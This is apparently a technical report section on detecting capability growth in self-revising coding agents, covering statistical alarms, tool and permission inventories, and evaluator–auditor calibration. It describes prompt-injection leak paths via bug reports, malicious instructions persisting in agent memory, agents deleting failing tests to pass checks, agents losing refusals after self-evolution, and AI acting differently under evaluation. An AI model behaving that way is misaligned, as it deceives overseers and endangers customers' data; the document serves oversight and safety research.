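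Slower growth takes longer to detect, but the agent gains less before the alarm. At a quarter of a point per promotion, the chart with an alarm level of 5 would raise an alarm at revision 13 instead of revision 6, after a total gain of 3.25 points. Random error matters more over the longer period, so the actual time of the alarm would vary widely.

The company can also detect growth sooner by using larger tests. With 1,600 tasks per revision, the standard error falls to one point, and the chart raises an alarm at revision 4, two revisions earlier, while still averaging 931 revisions before a false alarm. However, this requires four times as many tasks at every revision, including those where nothing has changed.

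## What can the list of added tools, skills and permissions reveal that scores cannot?

The statistical tests all need scores, and a score reflects only the tasks that someone thought to include. If the coding agent gains a way to leak customer data, its success rate on 400 exploit tasks may not change. But the promotion history lists the tools, skills and permissions that each revision added. The company can use those lists to work out what the agent has become able to do, without running any tasks.

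### Keeping an inventory

An inventory lists everything one revision of the agent has to work with. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into seven functions, including handling long inputs, scheduling work among subagents, and enforcing permissions. These functions make a good checklist because they cover changes that a list of tools would miss. For example, a better way of summarising earlier steps adds no tool but may let the agent finish a longer attack.

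Suppose the coding agent from the earlier examples has a different history. It gains access to private customer files at revision 3, to pages written by outsiders at revision 6, and to a messaging service at revision 9.

| | Revision 0 | Added by revision 8 | Added at revision 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read and edit code, run tests | Page reader | Message sender |
| Skills | None | Sorting bug reports | None |
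| Memory | Notes on past repairs | None | None |
| Data access | One code directory | Customer files, outsiders' pages | None |
| Permissions | No network | None | Messages to any address |

Comparing revision 9 with its predecessor shows only the last column, which looks like a routine addition. Comparing it with revision 0 shows the last two columns together. As with scores, the result depends on the reference revision.

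Tool names can understate what an agent can do. Even at revision 0, the coding agent could edit files and run tests, so it could write almost any program and run it as a test. Its limits were the directories and connections open to the test process. The inventory should therefore list the permissions the operating system enforces, even where the tool descriptions differ.

The list of tools that the model sees can also be misleading. *Phronix* (Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns an agent's past work into new tools and skills. Once it has more than 64 of these, it shows the model two dispatcher tools that give access to the rest, instead of listing each one. An inventory based on the visible list would get shorter at that point, even though the collection had grown. The system also checks for new tools every minute and makes them available without a restart,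 so an inventory taken at promotion could soon be out of date. The company would have to freeze the collection at each promotion or treat every addition as a new revision.

### Finding newly possible sequences

An outsider can make an agent leak a company's private data by hiding an instruction in a bug report that the agent reads and follows. This requires the agent to be able to access private data, read the outsider's text and send data out.

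| Revision | Private data | Outsiders' text | Way to send data out | Leak possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the three additions would allow this leak alone. At revision 9, the path exists even if no run has ever followed it.

A program can find such paths if the inventory gives each tool's requirements and effects. It starts with an empty set of conditions, applies every tool whose requirements are met, and adds the effects to the set. Reading a customer file adds "private data present", and reading a bug report adds "outsider's text present". Sending a message when both conditions hold adds "leak possible". The program repeats this until nothing new appears. It always stops because the list of possible effects is finite and it never removes one from the set. Subtracting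 the result for revision 0 from the result for revision 9 gives everything that became possible in between.

Within a run, the leak occurs only if the agent sends the message after reading both the file and the report, which happens in two of the six possible orders. The additions could have been promoted in any order, since whichever came last would complete the path.

The result also depends on accurate descriptions of the tools. The example assumes that a company server fetches the outsiders' pages. If the agent could choose which web address to open, the path would already exist at revision 6, because the agent could put private data in the address. The inventory would then have to list the tool as able to send data, even though it seems only to read.

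Memory can extend a path across several runs. Even if the company allows each run to use only two of the three additions, one run could copy customer data into the notes file. A later run, with no access to customer files, could read those notes and a malicious bug report, then send a message. The program therefore has to treat the notes as something that one run writes and another reads. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* warns that an agent may also save an outsider's instruction in its memory or build it into a new tool. In its case study of Hermes, an open-source framework for agents that revise themselves, all 40 malicious inputs persisted.

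In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) studied a similar problem within single runs, where an agent reads a confidential file, summarises it and emails the summary outside the organisation. They recorded 357 runs of a Claude Sonnet agent on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. At each step, their monitor tracked the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. The first two measures can only rise during a run.

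On 72 test runs, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6%, with false alarms on 38.2%. The comparison is biased towards the monitor, because largely the same rules were used to track its state and to label runs as violations. Those rules couldn't detect whether private details had been removed from an email, so the language model may have been right in some cases where it disagreed with them. Still, a judge that sees only the final email cannot determine what the agent read before writing it.

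The company could apply the same idea to revisions by recording the highest levels each revision's permissions allow. Revision 3 would raise the level for data, and revision 9 would raise the level for tools. Revision 6 might change neither, because the monitor doesn't track whether the agent has read an outsider's text. The company would have to add that measure to find the path in this example.

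### Why testing every combination becomes costly

Adding a tool to an agent that has n tools creates n new pairs and n(n − 1)/2 new triples, so the 20th tool adds 19 pairs and 171 triples. Testing each new triple on 100 tasks would take 17,100 runs for a single promotion, compared with the 400 that the company uses to measure exploit skill. Since each triple has six possible orders, testing every order would take over 100,000 runs.

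Devarajan and colleagues mention a collection of roughly 1,150 learned tools. Adding one more would create about 1,150 new pairs and 660,000 new triples of tools, far too many to test one by one.

Grouping tools by their effects keeps the number of combinations manageable. Suppose that, of 20 tools, six can read private data, five can read outsiders' text and four can send data out. They form 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 triples, but all 120 are the same kind of leak path. The program has to find that path only once, and the company can then test a few examples. A new tool with exactly the same effects and permissions as an old one adds no new kind of path.

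These groups cover only the effects that somebody thought to list. Wei, Guan and colleagues warn that an addition that works correctly alone can change shared data or how other components behave. They recommend testing the combination before accepting it, and they consider how to validate combined behaviour an open problem. So the company still needs to test each revision as a whole, even if the program finds no new path.

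### Skills built from other skills

Combinations matter more when an agent saves them. A saved skill can turn a long sequence into one step that later skills can build on.

Lin (2026) demonstrates this in *Recursive Formation and First-Class Reuse of Compositional Capabilities* with FormCraft, a system that builds operations on lists of whole numbers. FormCraft records which operations each stored operation was made from. The collection grew from 12 records to 26 after seven goals, then to 38 after a second stage with 12 goals. Two of the 38 were templates that cannot run. During the second stage, the greatest depth of construction rose from four levels to ten.

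The number of records grew by less than half in that stage, while the depth more than doubled. Counting records alone would miss this. However, Lin designed the 12 goals as a chain of increasing depth, so the experiment shows that such growth is possible but doesn't show that an agent left to its own work would produce it.

Depth is also an imperfect measure of ability. Lin proves that two ways of grouping the same connected operations can behave identically despite different construction histories. If eight operations are joined one at a time, the final result is seven levels above the originals. Joining them in pairs, then repeatedly pairing the results, produces the same behavior in three levels. A sudden increase in depth is a reason to examine a skill, but it may reflect only how somebody assembled it.

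Storing skills can greatly reduce the work of using them again. Lin compared two searches for the same 12 goals. The search that had to rebuild each chain of operations tried 16,570 candidates, while the one that could select the finished operations directly tried 144. A large reduction was almost guaranteed, because the second search already had the answers stored. The reduction matters for a watched capability because an exploit that once took a long search might become a single call.

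Stored tools can also make a step limit less restrictive. Wei, Guan and colleagues report a demonstration in which a coding agent created tools for looking up and summarising spreadsheet data. Its first task took 3 tool calls instead of 13, although making the tools increased the time by 55%. At the same ratio, the coding agent's limit of forty steps would cover work that previously took about 170. One demonstration can't establish that ratio, but the company should check what a single step can now do before assuming that equal step limits allow equal amounts of work.

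Devarajan and colleagues ran Phronix, a larger example of accumulation, on 30 software repair tasks with three models. Starting from an empty collection, it created an average of 229, 924 and 782 capabilities per run with the respective models. When it repeated the same tasks with a full collection, it created fewer than two per task. This doesn't show that growth would stop on unfamiliar work. The figure of 1,150 tools appears only in a remark about the number of tokens needed to describe them to the model, which had reached about 95,000 per request, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of growth.

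When Phronix saves what it learned from a task, it adds and updates files but never deletes them. This is an example of the "capability ratchet" described earlier.

### Can an agent exceed its scope using only approved tools?

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) recommends limiting the tools from which an agent can build new skills. He argues that an agent restricted to approved tools "cannot synthesize capabilities that exceed its original scope". He also considers it safe to let agents combine existing skills by default. The leak at revision 9 seems to contradict this, since every tool involved was approved.

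Much of the disagreement is over what "scope" means. Let A be the set of approved tools, and let A* be everything an agent could do by using them in any finite sequence. A skill that only stores a sequence of approved tools is already in A*, so saving it doesn't make A* larger. In this sense Roitman is right, and Lin's definition of combined operations implies the same thing. The agent can save any number of these skills without gaining access to another file or service.

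People usually approve the tools in A, but A*, which also includes combinations of those tools, is much larger. A company can approve a file reader, a page reader and a message sender separately without anyone considering the leak they allow together. That leak enters A* when the company approves the third tool, even if the agent never writes a skill. If "scope" means the uses the company examined and accepted, an agent can exceed it using only approved tools.

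Skills also affect which parts of A* the agent can reach in practice. A sequence of 30 correct actions may be possible in principle but too unlikely to matter. Once the agent has saved the first 29 as a reliable skill, it needs only two steps, calling the skill and taking the last action. Its success rate could then rise sharply even though its permissions haven't changed.

Roitman's limit is strongest when the tools do narrow, fixed jobs, as in *SkillForge* (2026), a system for cloud technical support. Its skills contain instructions and reference documents but no scripts, and they can call only tools that the company has defined and verified. The limit is much weaker for the coding agent, because "edit files" and "run tests" together let it write and run almost any program. A* then includes everything the test process has permission to do.

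*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, seems to contradict Roitman, since it describes tool creation as expanding what an agent can do. The passage concerns agents that write new executable functions when their existing tools are insufficient. If such a function also brings a new permission or connection, A itself has grown, and Roitman's argument no longer applies. Wei, Guan and colleagues agree with *L3M* that a new capability should never bring new authority. They also recommend time limits on permissions, so that old ones don't accumulate indefinitely.

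The same problem arises in a promotion history when the company itself adds tools. Roitman's limit may hold between revisions 6 and 8, while the approved set stays the same, but it does not cover the growth of that set at revision 9.

Even strict permissions on each tool do not prevent the leak, because the agent may both read the file and send a message. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime in which an agent's visible tools can change while separate rules determine which resources it may use. The runtime then checks whether the specific data may go to the chosen destination, and some sensitive data require a single-use release. With such a rule, revision 9 could send a repair report to a customer but could not include another customer's file. The inventory needs to record these rules, since two revisions with identical tools may differ in whether the leak is possible.

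### What an inventory misses

An inventory shows what an agent could do, but not how often it would succeed or even try. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's experiments, 3% of code-debugging runs and 4% of system-administration runs ended in a violation, compared with 80% of data-handling runs and all 100 research and communication runs. Their statistical model nevertheless predicts that any run will end in a violation if it continues for long enough, because in the model risk builds up and a violation is permanent. An inventory used only to check whether a bad sequence is possible has a similar weakness, because with enough tools one nearly always will be.

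The number of stored tools is not a good substitute for a score either. The table shows the share of repair tasks that Devarajan and colleagues' agent solved without Phronix and with an initially empty collection.

| Model | Without Phronix | With Phronix | Capabilities created per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29% | 67% | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27% | 74% | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65% | 88% | 26.1 |

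GPT-5.5 created four times as many capabilities per task as GPT-5.4, but its success rate was only seven percentage points higher. Phronix's gains also come partly from extra attempts, since it could make up to five per task and the baseline figures come from one.

In the column without Phronix, replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol raised the success rate from 27% to 65% with the same basic harness. An inventory would list this as one changed line under "model", with no new tools, data or permissions, so the search for newly possible sequences would find nothing.

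Changes to the harness can have equally large effects without giving the agent access to anything new. Wei, Guan and colleagues cite a study in which revisions to the harness raised GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on spreadsheet tasks from 29.9% to 76.5%. The revisions improved spreadsheet previews, checks on finished work and recovery from failed tool calls. A reviewer looking only for new permissions would probably have considered these revisions harmless.

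Once a path exists, the inventory can't show further growth along it. Every revision after the ninth will have the same entry for the leak, whether hidden instructions succeed once in a thousand attempts or half the time. The company should therefore start testing a path when it first appears, in this case by placing hidden instructions in bug reports and counting how often a decoy customer file leaves the system. It can then track that rate from revision 9 onward, as it does the exploit rate.

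## What does it mean when the evaluator and the auditor disagree?

The company now has results from both the evaluator and the auditor for each revision of the coding agent. When plotted by revision, the two sets of results may rise together, move apart or stay flat.

The meaning of a disagreement depends on whether the evaluator and the auditor are measuring the same thing. If the evaluator credits revision 12 with repairing 70% of bugs, but the auditor rechecks the same repairs and accepts only 60%, at least one of them is wrong. If the evaluator's repair rate has risen and the auditor's exploit rate has not, both may be right, because the two rates measure different things.

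A single disagreement is weak evidence because gates often misjudge individual changes, so a gap that persists over several revisions is more informative. In the trading simulations of *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, the gate's verdicts matched later results little more than half the time. Safeguards raised the share of accepted updates that helped on unseen episodes from 9.3% to 29.5%, mainly because the gate accepted fewer updates, but the share of helpful candidates it accepted also fell, from 52.9% to 41.9%.

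| Evaluator's score | Auditor's result | Possible explanations | Test that helps separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The agent has grown, or both measurements share an error | Measure again with different tasks and a different kind of scorer |
| Rises | Flat | The agent has adapted to the evaluator's tasks, the evaluator has become lenient, or the audit misses real growth | Swap the tasks and the scorers |
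| Flat | Rises | The agent has become more able or more willing to do harm, or the audit has improved | Repeat the current audit on stored revisions, and add harmless versions of its tasks |
| Flat | Flat | Nothing has grown, or neither test can detect the growth | Give the agent a known advantage and see whether the scores rise |

### Both rise

When both series rise, real growth is the most likely explanation, especially if the evaluator and the auditor use different tasks. But a second judge is not always independent. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that judges with shared training data may have the same biases, even if their prompts differ. If the company's evaluator and auditor both rely on language models, both may accept a "repair" that deletes the failing test. Both series would then rise as the agent learned to do this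 more often.

The company can check without relying on anyone's judgement. It can run each exploit against a sealed copy of the target to see whether the exploit gains access, or test each repair with files that the agent cannot edit.

It can also check whether the growth comes from something the agent has learned. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* tests each agent with and without its stored memories or skills. Turning off the skills lowered the score for one method, SkillBoost, by an average of 1.238 in the benchmark's own units. The agent using another method, SkillOpt, scored 0.763 above the baseline on familiar kinds of episode, but turning off its skills made almost no difference, so it is less clear that they produced the gain.

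### Only the evaluator's score rises

An agent that has adapted to the evaluator's tasks should improve little on the auditor's. SkillOpt follows this pattern. On unseen episodes with different market conditions or trading opponents, it scored 0.273 below an agent that had learned nothing. The evaluator's and auditor's scores can also diverge when the evaluator becomes more lenient, even if the agent hasn't changed.

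The company can distinguish these explanations by running revisions 0 and 12 on both sets of tasks and having both scorers mark every attempt. The table shows the gains it might find in each case, in percentage points.

| Scorer and tasks | Lenient evaluator | Agent adapted to the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's scorer, evaluator's tasks | 12 | 12 |
| Evaluator's scorer, auditor's tasks | 11 | 2 |
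| Auditor's scorer, evaluator's tasks | 2 | 11 |
| Auditor's scorer, auditor's tasks | 1 | 1 |

If the evaluator is lenient, the gain also appears when it scores the auditor's tasks. If the agent has adapted to the evaluator's tasks, the gain appears only on those tasks, no matter who scores them. Real histories can contain both leniency and adaptation.

The more worrying possibility is that the agent has become more capable and the audit missed it, perhaps because the auditor's tasks are too hard to show a moderate improvement. If the tasks were swapped, the gain would again appear only on the evaluator's tasks, which would look like adaptation. The company should therefore test the agent on a third set of fresh tasks, at a range of difficulties, before it dismisses the evaluator's result.

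### Only the auditor's result rises

SEAgent learns to operate a computer by setting itself increasingly difficult tasks based on its recent failures. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested it before and after this training on RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for computer-use agents. Judged by fixed rules, SEAgent completed an unsafe action in 39.5% of tests before training and 55.3% after. Its result improved in one category, which involved reCAPTCHA checks.

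SEAgent was trained to improve its ordinary task scores, so those may have risen too. But a record of task scores alone would not have shown the rise in unsafe completions. The published result also compares the agent only once before and once after training, so it can't show whether unsafe completions rose gradually.

An agent may complete more unsafe actions because it has become more capable, more willing, or both. Willingness was clearly part of the change in SEAgent. The original agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, while the trained one followed the instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

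Shao and colleagues give more detailed figures for SE-Agent, a separate coding agent with a similar name. It repaired software over three rounds and wrote summaries of strategies that had worked. The researchers then tested it on requests for harmful code, with and without those summaries in its prompt.

| | Without the summaries | With the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Produced the harmful result | 0.6% | 20.6% |
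| Neither | 0% | 25.0% |

The underlying model was the same in both tests, so the agent may already have been able to write much of this code. Its refusals would have hidden that ability from any test that counted only harmful results. The company can check this with harmless tasks that require the same skill, such as attacking a practice system. If success on those tasks hasn't changed, the agent has probably become more willing rather than more able. The deployed agent is more dangerous in either case, but restoring its refusals would not remove an ability it has gained.

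The audit may also have improved. Gong and colleagues warn that a newly discovered failure may have existed in earlier versions, so the auditor should try any new attack on the stored revisions too. They recommend reporting the number of newly discovered failures separately from changes in risk over time, since a more thorough search will find more failures even in an unchanged agent.

A rise in the auditor's series does not always stop a promotion. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a system in which a critic reviews each new skill but cannot block it. The system substitutes a repaired version if that version still loads and has a lower estimated risk. Otherwise the original skill enters the library, with the critic's findings attached to its history. The system can retire the skill later, for example after two harmful uses. A promotion in such a record is therefore not evidence that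 the audit found nothing wrong.

### Neither rises

Two flat series are weaker evidence of no growth than they appear, because even a perfectly designed test has limited precision. If revisions 0 and 12 both score 20% on separate sets of 400 exploit tasks, a 95% confidence interval for the difference still includes growth of up to about 5.5 points. Both series will also stay flat if the tasks are so easy that every revision solves them, or so hard that none does.

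Weak elicitation can hide growth too. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* gives indirect evidence from an experiment that transferred one model's learned skills to three others. The same SkillBoost method raised the score by 0.27 with the smallest model, 0.03 with the middle one and 1.96 with the largest. A company that tested the skills only with the middle model would have recorded almost no growth. Upgrading to the largest model might then have produced a sudden jump, even though part of the cause was already in the harness. The company can look for such hidden growth by testing each harness with the strongest model available, the best prompts it knows and several attempts per task.

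The agent may also have improved at something nobody tests. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar notes that no finite set of measurements can guarantee that capabilities outside it are preserved. Such a set also cannot rule out their growth. For example, the coding agent could become better at persuading employees to approve its changes while its repair rate and exploit rate stayed the same. The inventory of tools and permissions can suggest what else to test, but it would not reveal a growing skill that needs no new access.

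Gong and colleagues also note that AI systems may behave differently when they expect an evaluation.

A flat series of scores may describe only one revision. *SHE*, a method for evolving safety harnesses, accepted a candidate at round 5 and no other until round 17. Its best score stayed flat between those rounds because the harness didn't change, so the flat stretch gives no information about the rejected candidates.

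The company can check whether its tests detect growth at all by deliberately making revision 0 more capable. It can give revision 0 a written guide to a technique that the exploit tasks require, or replace its model with a much stronger one, and then repeat both sets of tests. If neither score rises, two flat series are only weak evidence that the later revisions did not become more capable. If both rise, the tests can detect at least that kind of growth, though perhaps not a smaller or different kind.

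### Correcting for the evaluator's error

When the evaluator and the auditor measure the same thing, the company can use the auditor's results to estimate the evaluator's error and correct for it. Lonkar calls this calibration. It needs a reference procedure, a more trusted and usually slower way to score an attempt. For example, a program could verify the outcome, or people could judge it without knowing which revision produced it.

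The company draws a separate calibration sample of tasks and runs both the candidate and the revision it is compared with on each one. It then scores every attempt by both methods, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each task, the evaluator's error is

w = (candidate's gain according to the evaluator) − (candidate's gain according to the reference procedure).

If the evaluator overrates both revisions by the same amount, the errors cancel and w is zero. The problem arises when it overrates the candidate more, perhaps because a judge model gives higher scores to the candidate's new writing style. Any update could change the style, so Lonkar requires a fresh calibration sample for each candidate.

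The true average gain is the evaluator's average gain minus its average error. Since both averages are uncertain, the gate uses a low estimate of the gain and a high estimate of the error:

L = [ḡ − √(2 ln(1/e) / n)] − [w̄ + √(8 ln(1/c) / m)].

Here ḡ is the average gain over n evaluation tasks, and w̄ is the average error over m calibration tasks. The values e and c are the shares of the error budget given to the two estimates. The candidate passes the improvement test only if L is at least the required gain.

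Lonkar tested this in a simulation of 3,000 campaigns, each with ten candidates. Each candidate was equally likely to be beneficial, with a true gain of 0.25, or harmful, with a true loss of 0.10. The required gain was 0.05. When the evaluator overstated every gain by 0.25, a gate without the correction accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 campaigns. The other three campaigns probably had no harmful candidates, since chance alone would produce about three such campaigns. The corrected gate accepted no harmful candidates in any campaign.

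The contrast depends heavily on the chosen numbers. An error of 0.25 turns a loss of 0.10 into an apparent gain of 0.15, well above the required 0.05. With an error of 0.10, the same candidate would appear to make no difference, and even the uncorrected gate accepted no harmful candidates. The simulation tested no real agent, so it does not show how large the errors of real evaluators are.

Calibration also fails if the calibration tasks are unrepresentative. In another 3,000 campaigns, the evaluator overstated gains by 0.25 on the gate's tasks but by only 0.05 on the calibration tasks. After the correction, a harmful candidate still appeared to gain 0.10. The gate accepted at least one harmful candidate in every campaign, even with samples of 100,000. This could happen in practice if the auditor calibrated the evaluator on short, simple repairs and the gate used long ones.

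### What calibration costs

To make it very likely that a candidate passes when its true effect is g beyond the threshold, Lonkar gives these sufficient sample sizes:

n ≥ 8 ln(1/e) / (λ²g²) and m ≥ 32 ln(1/c) / ((1 − λ)²g²),

where λ is the share of the gap g set aside for uncertainty in the evaluation sample. Suppose the total error budget is 5%, the gate uses two metrics, and this is its tenth audit event, counting tests of candidates and bridge tests together. The error shares e and c are then each about 0.0076%. With an effect 0.1 beyond the threshold and an even split, the formulas give about 30,000 evaluation tasks and 121,000 calibration tasks for each metric. The calibration sample is four times as large because w, a difference between two gains, can range from −2 to 2, while a gain can range only from −1 to 1.

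The reference procedure must score two attempts for each calibration task, or 242,000 attempts in total. At five minutes per attempt, a person would need about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work. A program that checks results automatically would greatly reduce this work, but the company could then often use that program as its evaluator.

These sizes allow for the worst possible scatter in the errors. Suppose instead that the two methods disagree about the gain on only 5% of tasks, by one full point each time. Under the usual normal approximation, about 480 calibration tasks would be enough to estimate the average error to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. That sample would not provide the guarantee for the whole run of candidates, but it would still be large enough to detect an error as large as the one in the simulation.

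### When the evaluator hides growth

An upper limit on a watched capability needs the opposite correction, because the dangerous evaluator is one that understates gains. The gate uses a high estimate of the gain and a low estimate of the error:

U = [ḡ + √(2 ln(1/e) / n)] − [w̄ − √(8 ln(1/c) / m)],

and the candidate passes only if U is within the limit. This is an adaptation of Lonkar's formula and not part of the original method.

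Suppose the coding agent's true exploit rate rises from 20% to 32%, but the evaluator misses a quarter of revision 12's successful exploits because they use an unfamiliar technique. On 400 tasks, it records 96 successes (24%) instead of 128 (32%). The growth appears to be four points instead of 12, well within the company's limit of ten. The evaluator's average error is −8 points, and subtracting it from the measured growth gives the true 12 points.

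If the auditor checked only the recorded successes, it would miss this error, because all 96 are genuine. The other 32 genuine successes are among the 304 recorded failures. A random check of 30 of those failures would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one of the 32. An audit of a watched capability should therefore include attempts that the evaluator marked as failures.

### When the evaluator changes

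Evaluator drift is a change over time in the standard an evaluator uses to judge updates. It can happen when a provider updates a judge model, or when the evaluator learns from the agent's outputs. Gong and colleagues note that such an evaluator may become more permissive. If the developer revises the evaluator using outputs it previously selected, the revision may also reinforce its blind spots.

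Rescoring stored attempts exposes drift in the evaluator. The company could keep 100 correct and 100 faulty repairs and rescore them at every promotion. Suppose the evaluator always accepts all the correct repairs, but the number of faulty ones it accepts rises from 5 to 12. The score of an agent that truly repairs 60% of bugs would then rise from 62% to 64.8% even if the agent had not improved.

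Gong and colleagues distinguish drift from selection distortion, in which a biased evaluator repeatedly favours the wrong candidates. This can happen even if its standard never changes. Rescoring old attempts would not reveal the bias, because it is the same every time. The company would need an independent measurement of all the candidates, including the rejected ones.

Gong and colleagues propose measuring the distortion as the average risk of the selected candidates minus the average risk of all those proposed. If two candidates have harmful-action rates of 10% and 30%, their average is 20%, so a gate that always selects the second has a selection shift of +10 percentage points. The same calculation works for a watched capability. If the coding agent's candidates average 0.2 points above their predecessor on exploit tasks and the promoted ones average one point above it, the gate's choices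 account for 0.8 points of the growth at each promotion. A gate that rewards bug repair would produce this shift unintentionally if the candidates that repair more bugs also tend to write better exploits.

### Measuring the safety of promotions

Chen and colleagues propose several measures for a record of promotions, in addition to the negative-evidence coverage described earlier. They present these as proposals rather than established metrics. The Safe Promotion Rate is

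(number of safe promotions) / (number of all promotions).

For Chen and colleagues, promotion means giving something the agent has learned a more lasting, general or active role, such as turning a note about one repair into a standing rule. A promotion is safe if it meets four conditions:

- The developer has authorised the new role.
- The relevant safety properties still hold where the agent will use the change.
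- The decision has not discarded evidence against the change.
- A later reader can trace the change back to its source.

If nine of the coding agent's 12 promotions meet the conditions, one fails and the company cannot assess the other two, the rate is 75%. Chen and colleagues would report the two unassessed promotions alongside that rate. If there are no promotions, the rate is undefined, so a system that never changes doesn't get a perfect score.

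Accretion can occur even when the Safe Promotion Rate is high, because each promotion is judged separately. Chen and colleagues' Boundary Drift instead measures how far each revision's decisions are from the first revision's, using a distance formula chosen in advance. To calculate it, the developer gives every revision the same safety questions and records its decisions, such as whether it refuses or asks for confirmation.

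Suppose there are 50 questions, the distance is the share of decisions that differ, and each promotion changes one decision that no earlier promotion changed. Each version would differ from the last by only 2%, but after 12 promotions the Boundary Drift would be 24%. That figure would be the same whether the 12 changes made the agent safer or less safe, so the company also has to look at which decisions changed. Boundary Drift would also miss growth in exploit skill that left all 50 decisions the same.

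## What have long records of agent revisions shown so far?

Several research teams have published long records of revisions to real agents. These records show how growth spreads over many revisions, and whether small steps can add up to a change that no single test would have revealed. Nearly all of the teams wanted the growth they recorded, so we can't tell from their records how often unwanted growth goes unnoticed.

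### A branching archive

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent rewrite its own program over 80 iterations. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. They used tests instead of a proof.

The first agent had a fixed language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each iteration, an agent from the archive read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and built it into a copy of itself. The copy joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. High-scoring agents with few offspring were most likely to be chosen as parents, but any agent in the archive could be chosen.

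The original agent solved 20.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the best agent in the archive solved 50.0%. Revisions had enabled the best agent to edit files by replacing short passages, make several attempts at a task, and have a model choose among the attempts.

Its ancestors' scores didn't rise steadily. The ancestors from iterations 4 and 56 each scored lower than their parents, so a gate that required improvement would have rejected both. Either drop could be partly due to chance, because most agents attempted at most 60 tasks and only the strongest attempted 200. A 40% score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points.

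The growth also depended on the agent getting better at revising itself. In a comparison run, the original agent wrote every change, and the early gains soon tapered off. In another, each new agent built on the latest working version instead of on an archive, so one bad change made later improvement harder. Both runs performed worse than the full system by the end.

An archive makes it harder to control a watched capability. Rejecting a revision normally removes it from the line of development, but a low-scoring agent in an archive can become a parent many iterations later. If such an agent were unusually good at writing exploits, its descendants could inherit that skill long after everyone had stopped looking at that agent. The company would have to test every agent still eligible as a parent, as well as the one in use.

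### Thirty versions and a third of a point each

In *Sports Agent*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial system that answers questions about sport. The system collects failures from daily use and turns recurring ones into small edits to its prompt and skills. They tested 30 successive versions on the same set of questions. The score combines general quality, such as readability, with factual correctness and other criteria specific to the product.

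The score rose from 78.2 at version 1 to 89.0 at version 30, a gain of 10.8 points over 29 changes, or about 0.37 points per change. But it rose by about 0.63 points per change until it peaked at 89.5 at version 19, then fell by half a point over the next 11 changes. A forecast based on the overall average would have missed that growth had stopped.

Whether a single step would stand out depends on the noise in each score. Suppose the test had 500 questions and the change in score between neighbouring versions had a standard deviation of 15 points across questions. The average change would then have a standard error of about 0.67 points. A typical gain of 0.37 points would be little more than half a standard error, while the total gain of 10.8 points would be about 16 standard errors. A flag set at three standard errors would require a gain of about two points, and the test would need roughly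 15,000 questions for a typical step to reach it.

The actual gate accepts a set of edits only if the gain on held-out questions exceeds a noise threshold, and otherwise keeps the existing version. The average gain in the 30-version record can still be as small as 0.37 points because that record uses the fixed set of questions, while the gate uses questions from recent traffic. An edit can greatly improve results on the current week's failures but barely change the score on a broad test.

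Two case studies show how large gains at the gate can be. An edit instructing the agent to support factual claims with retrieved evidence raised the held-out score from 65.31 to 71.10. In a separate experiment, an edit to the skill for career statistics added 9.29 points on questions relevant to that skill. These gains shouldn't be added together, because they come from different experiments and different questions. Someone reading a promotion history that kept only the gate's figures might add them anyway and get about 15 points, more than the total gain over the whole 30-version record.

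After each round, the system also merges or retires skills. The resulting version may score lower than the version just selected, by default up to the noise threshold. If that threshold were one point, 29 rounds of these changes could in principle lower the score by 29 points without failing a check. A gate that compares each revision only with its predecessor has the same weakness. Testing every version on the fixed set would expose such a decline.

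Chen and colleagues recommend running regression tests on a fixed set at every round. But once a team uses those results to decide which versions to release, the set is no longer an independent test of growth.

Live results have the opposite problem, because the tasks change even when the agent doesn't. Before the team introduced this system, weekly factual accuracy fell from 88% to 75% in eight weeks, although the configuration barely changed. Users' interests shifted with the season, and over six months the team added three data sources and modified more than 100 data fields. An agent's accuracy on live questions could therefore fall even as it became more capable.

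### A ledger of promotion decisions

The most detailed record comes from *CoTrace* (2026), which follows agents that work through the command line. It alternates between changing the harness and training the language model, and tests each change separately on the same 102 tasks. A candidate passes if it newly solves more tasks than it newly fails, or if the two numbers are equal and the test ran without technical faults.

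The table shows one chain of decisions. The chain started with Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, which was trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. The original agent solved 78 tasks.

| Candidate | Tasks solved | Newly solved and newly failed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness 1 | 78 | 7 and 7 | Promoted on a tie |
| Model 1 | 79 | 8 and 8 | Promoted |
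| Harness 2 | 80 | Not recorded | Promoted |
| Model 2 | 84 | 14 and 9 | Promoted |
| Harness 3 | 86 | Not recorded | Promoted |
| Model 3 | 88 | 10 and 8 | Promoted |
| Harness 4 | 90 | 3 and 1 | Promoted |
| Model 4 | 85 | 4 and 7 | Rejected |

The second and third columns come from separate test runs, so they don't always match. For example, the first trained model gained one task in one comparison and none in the other.

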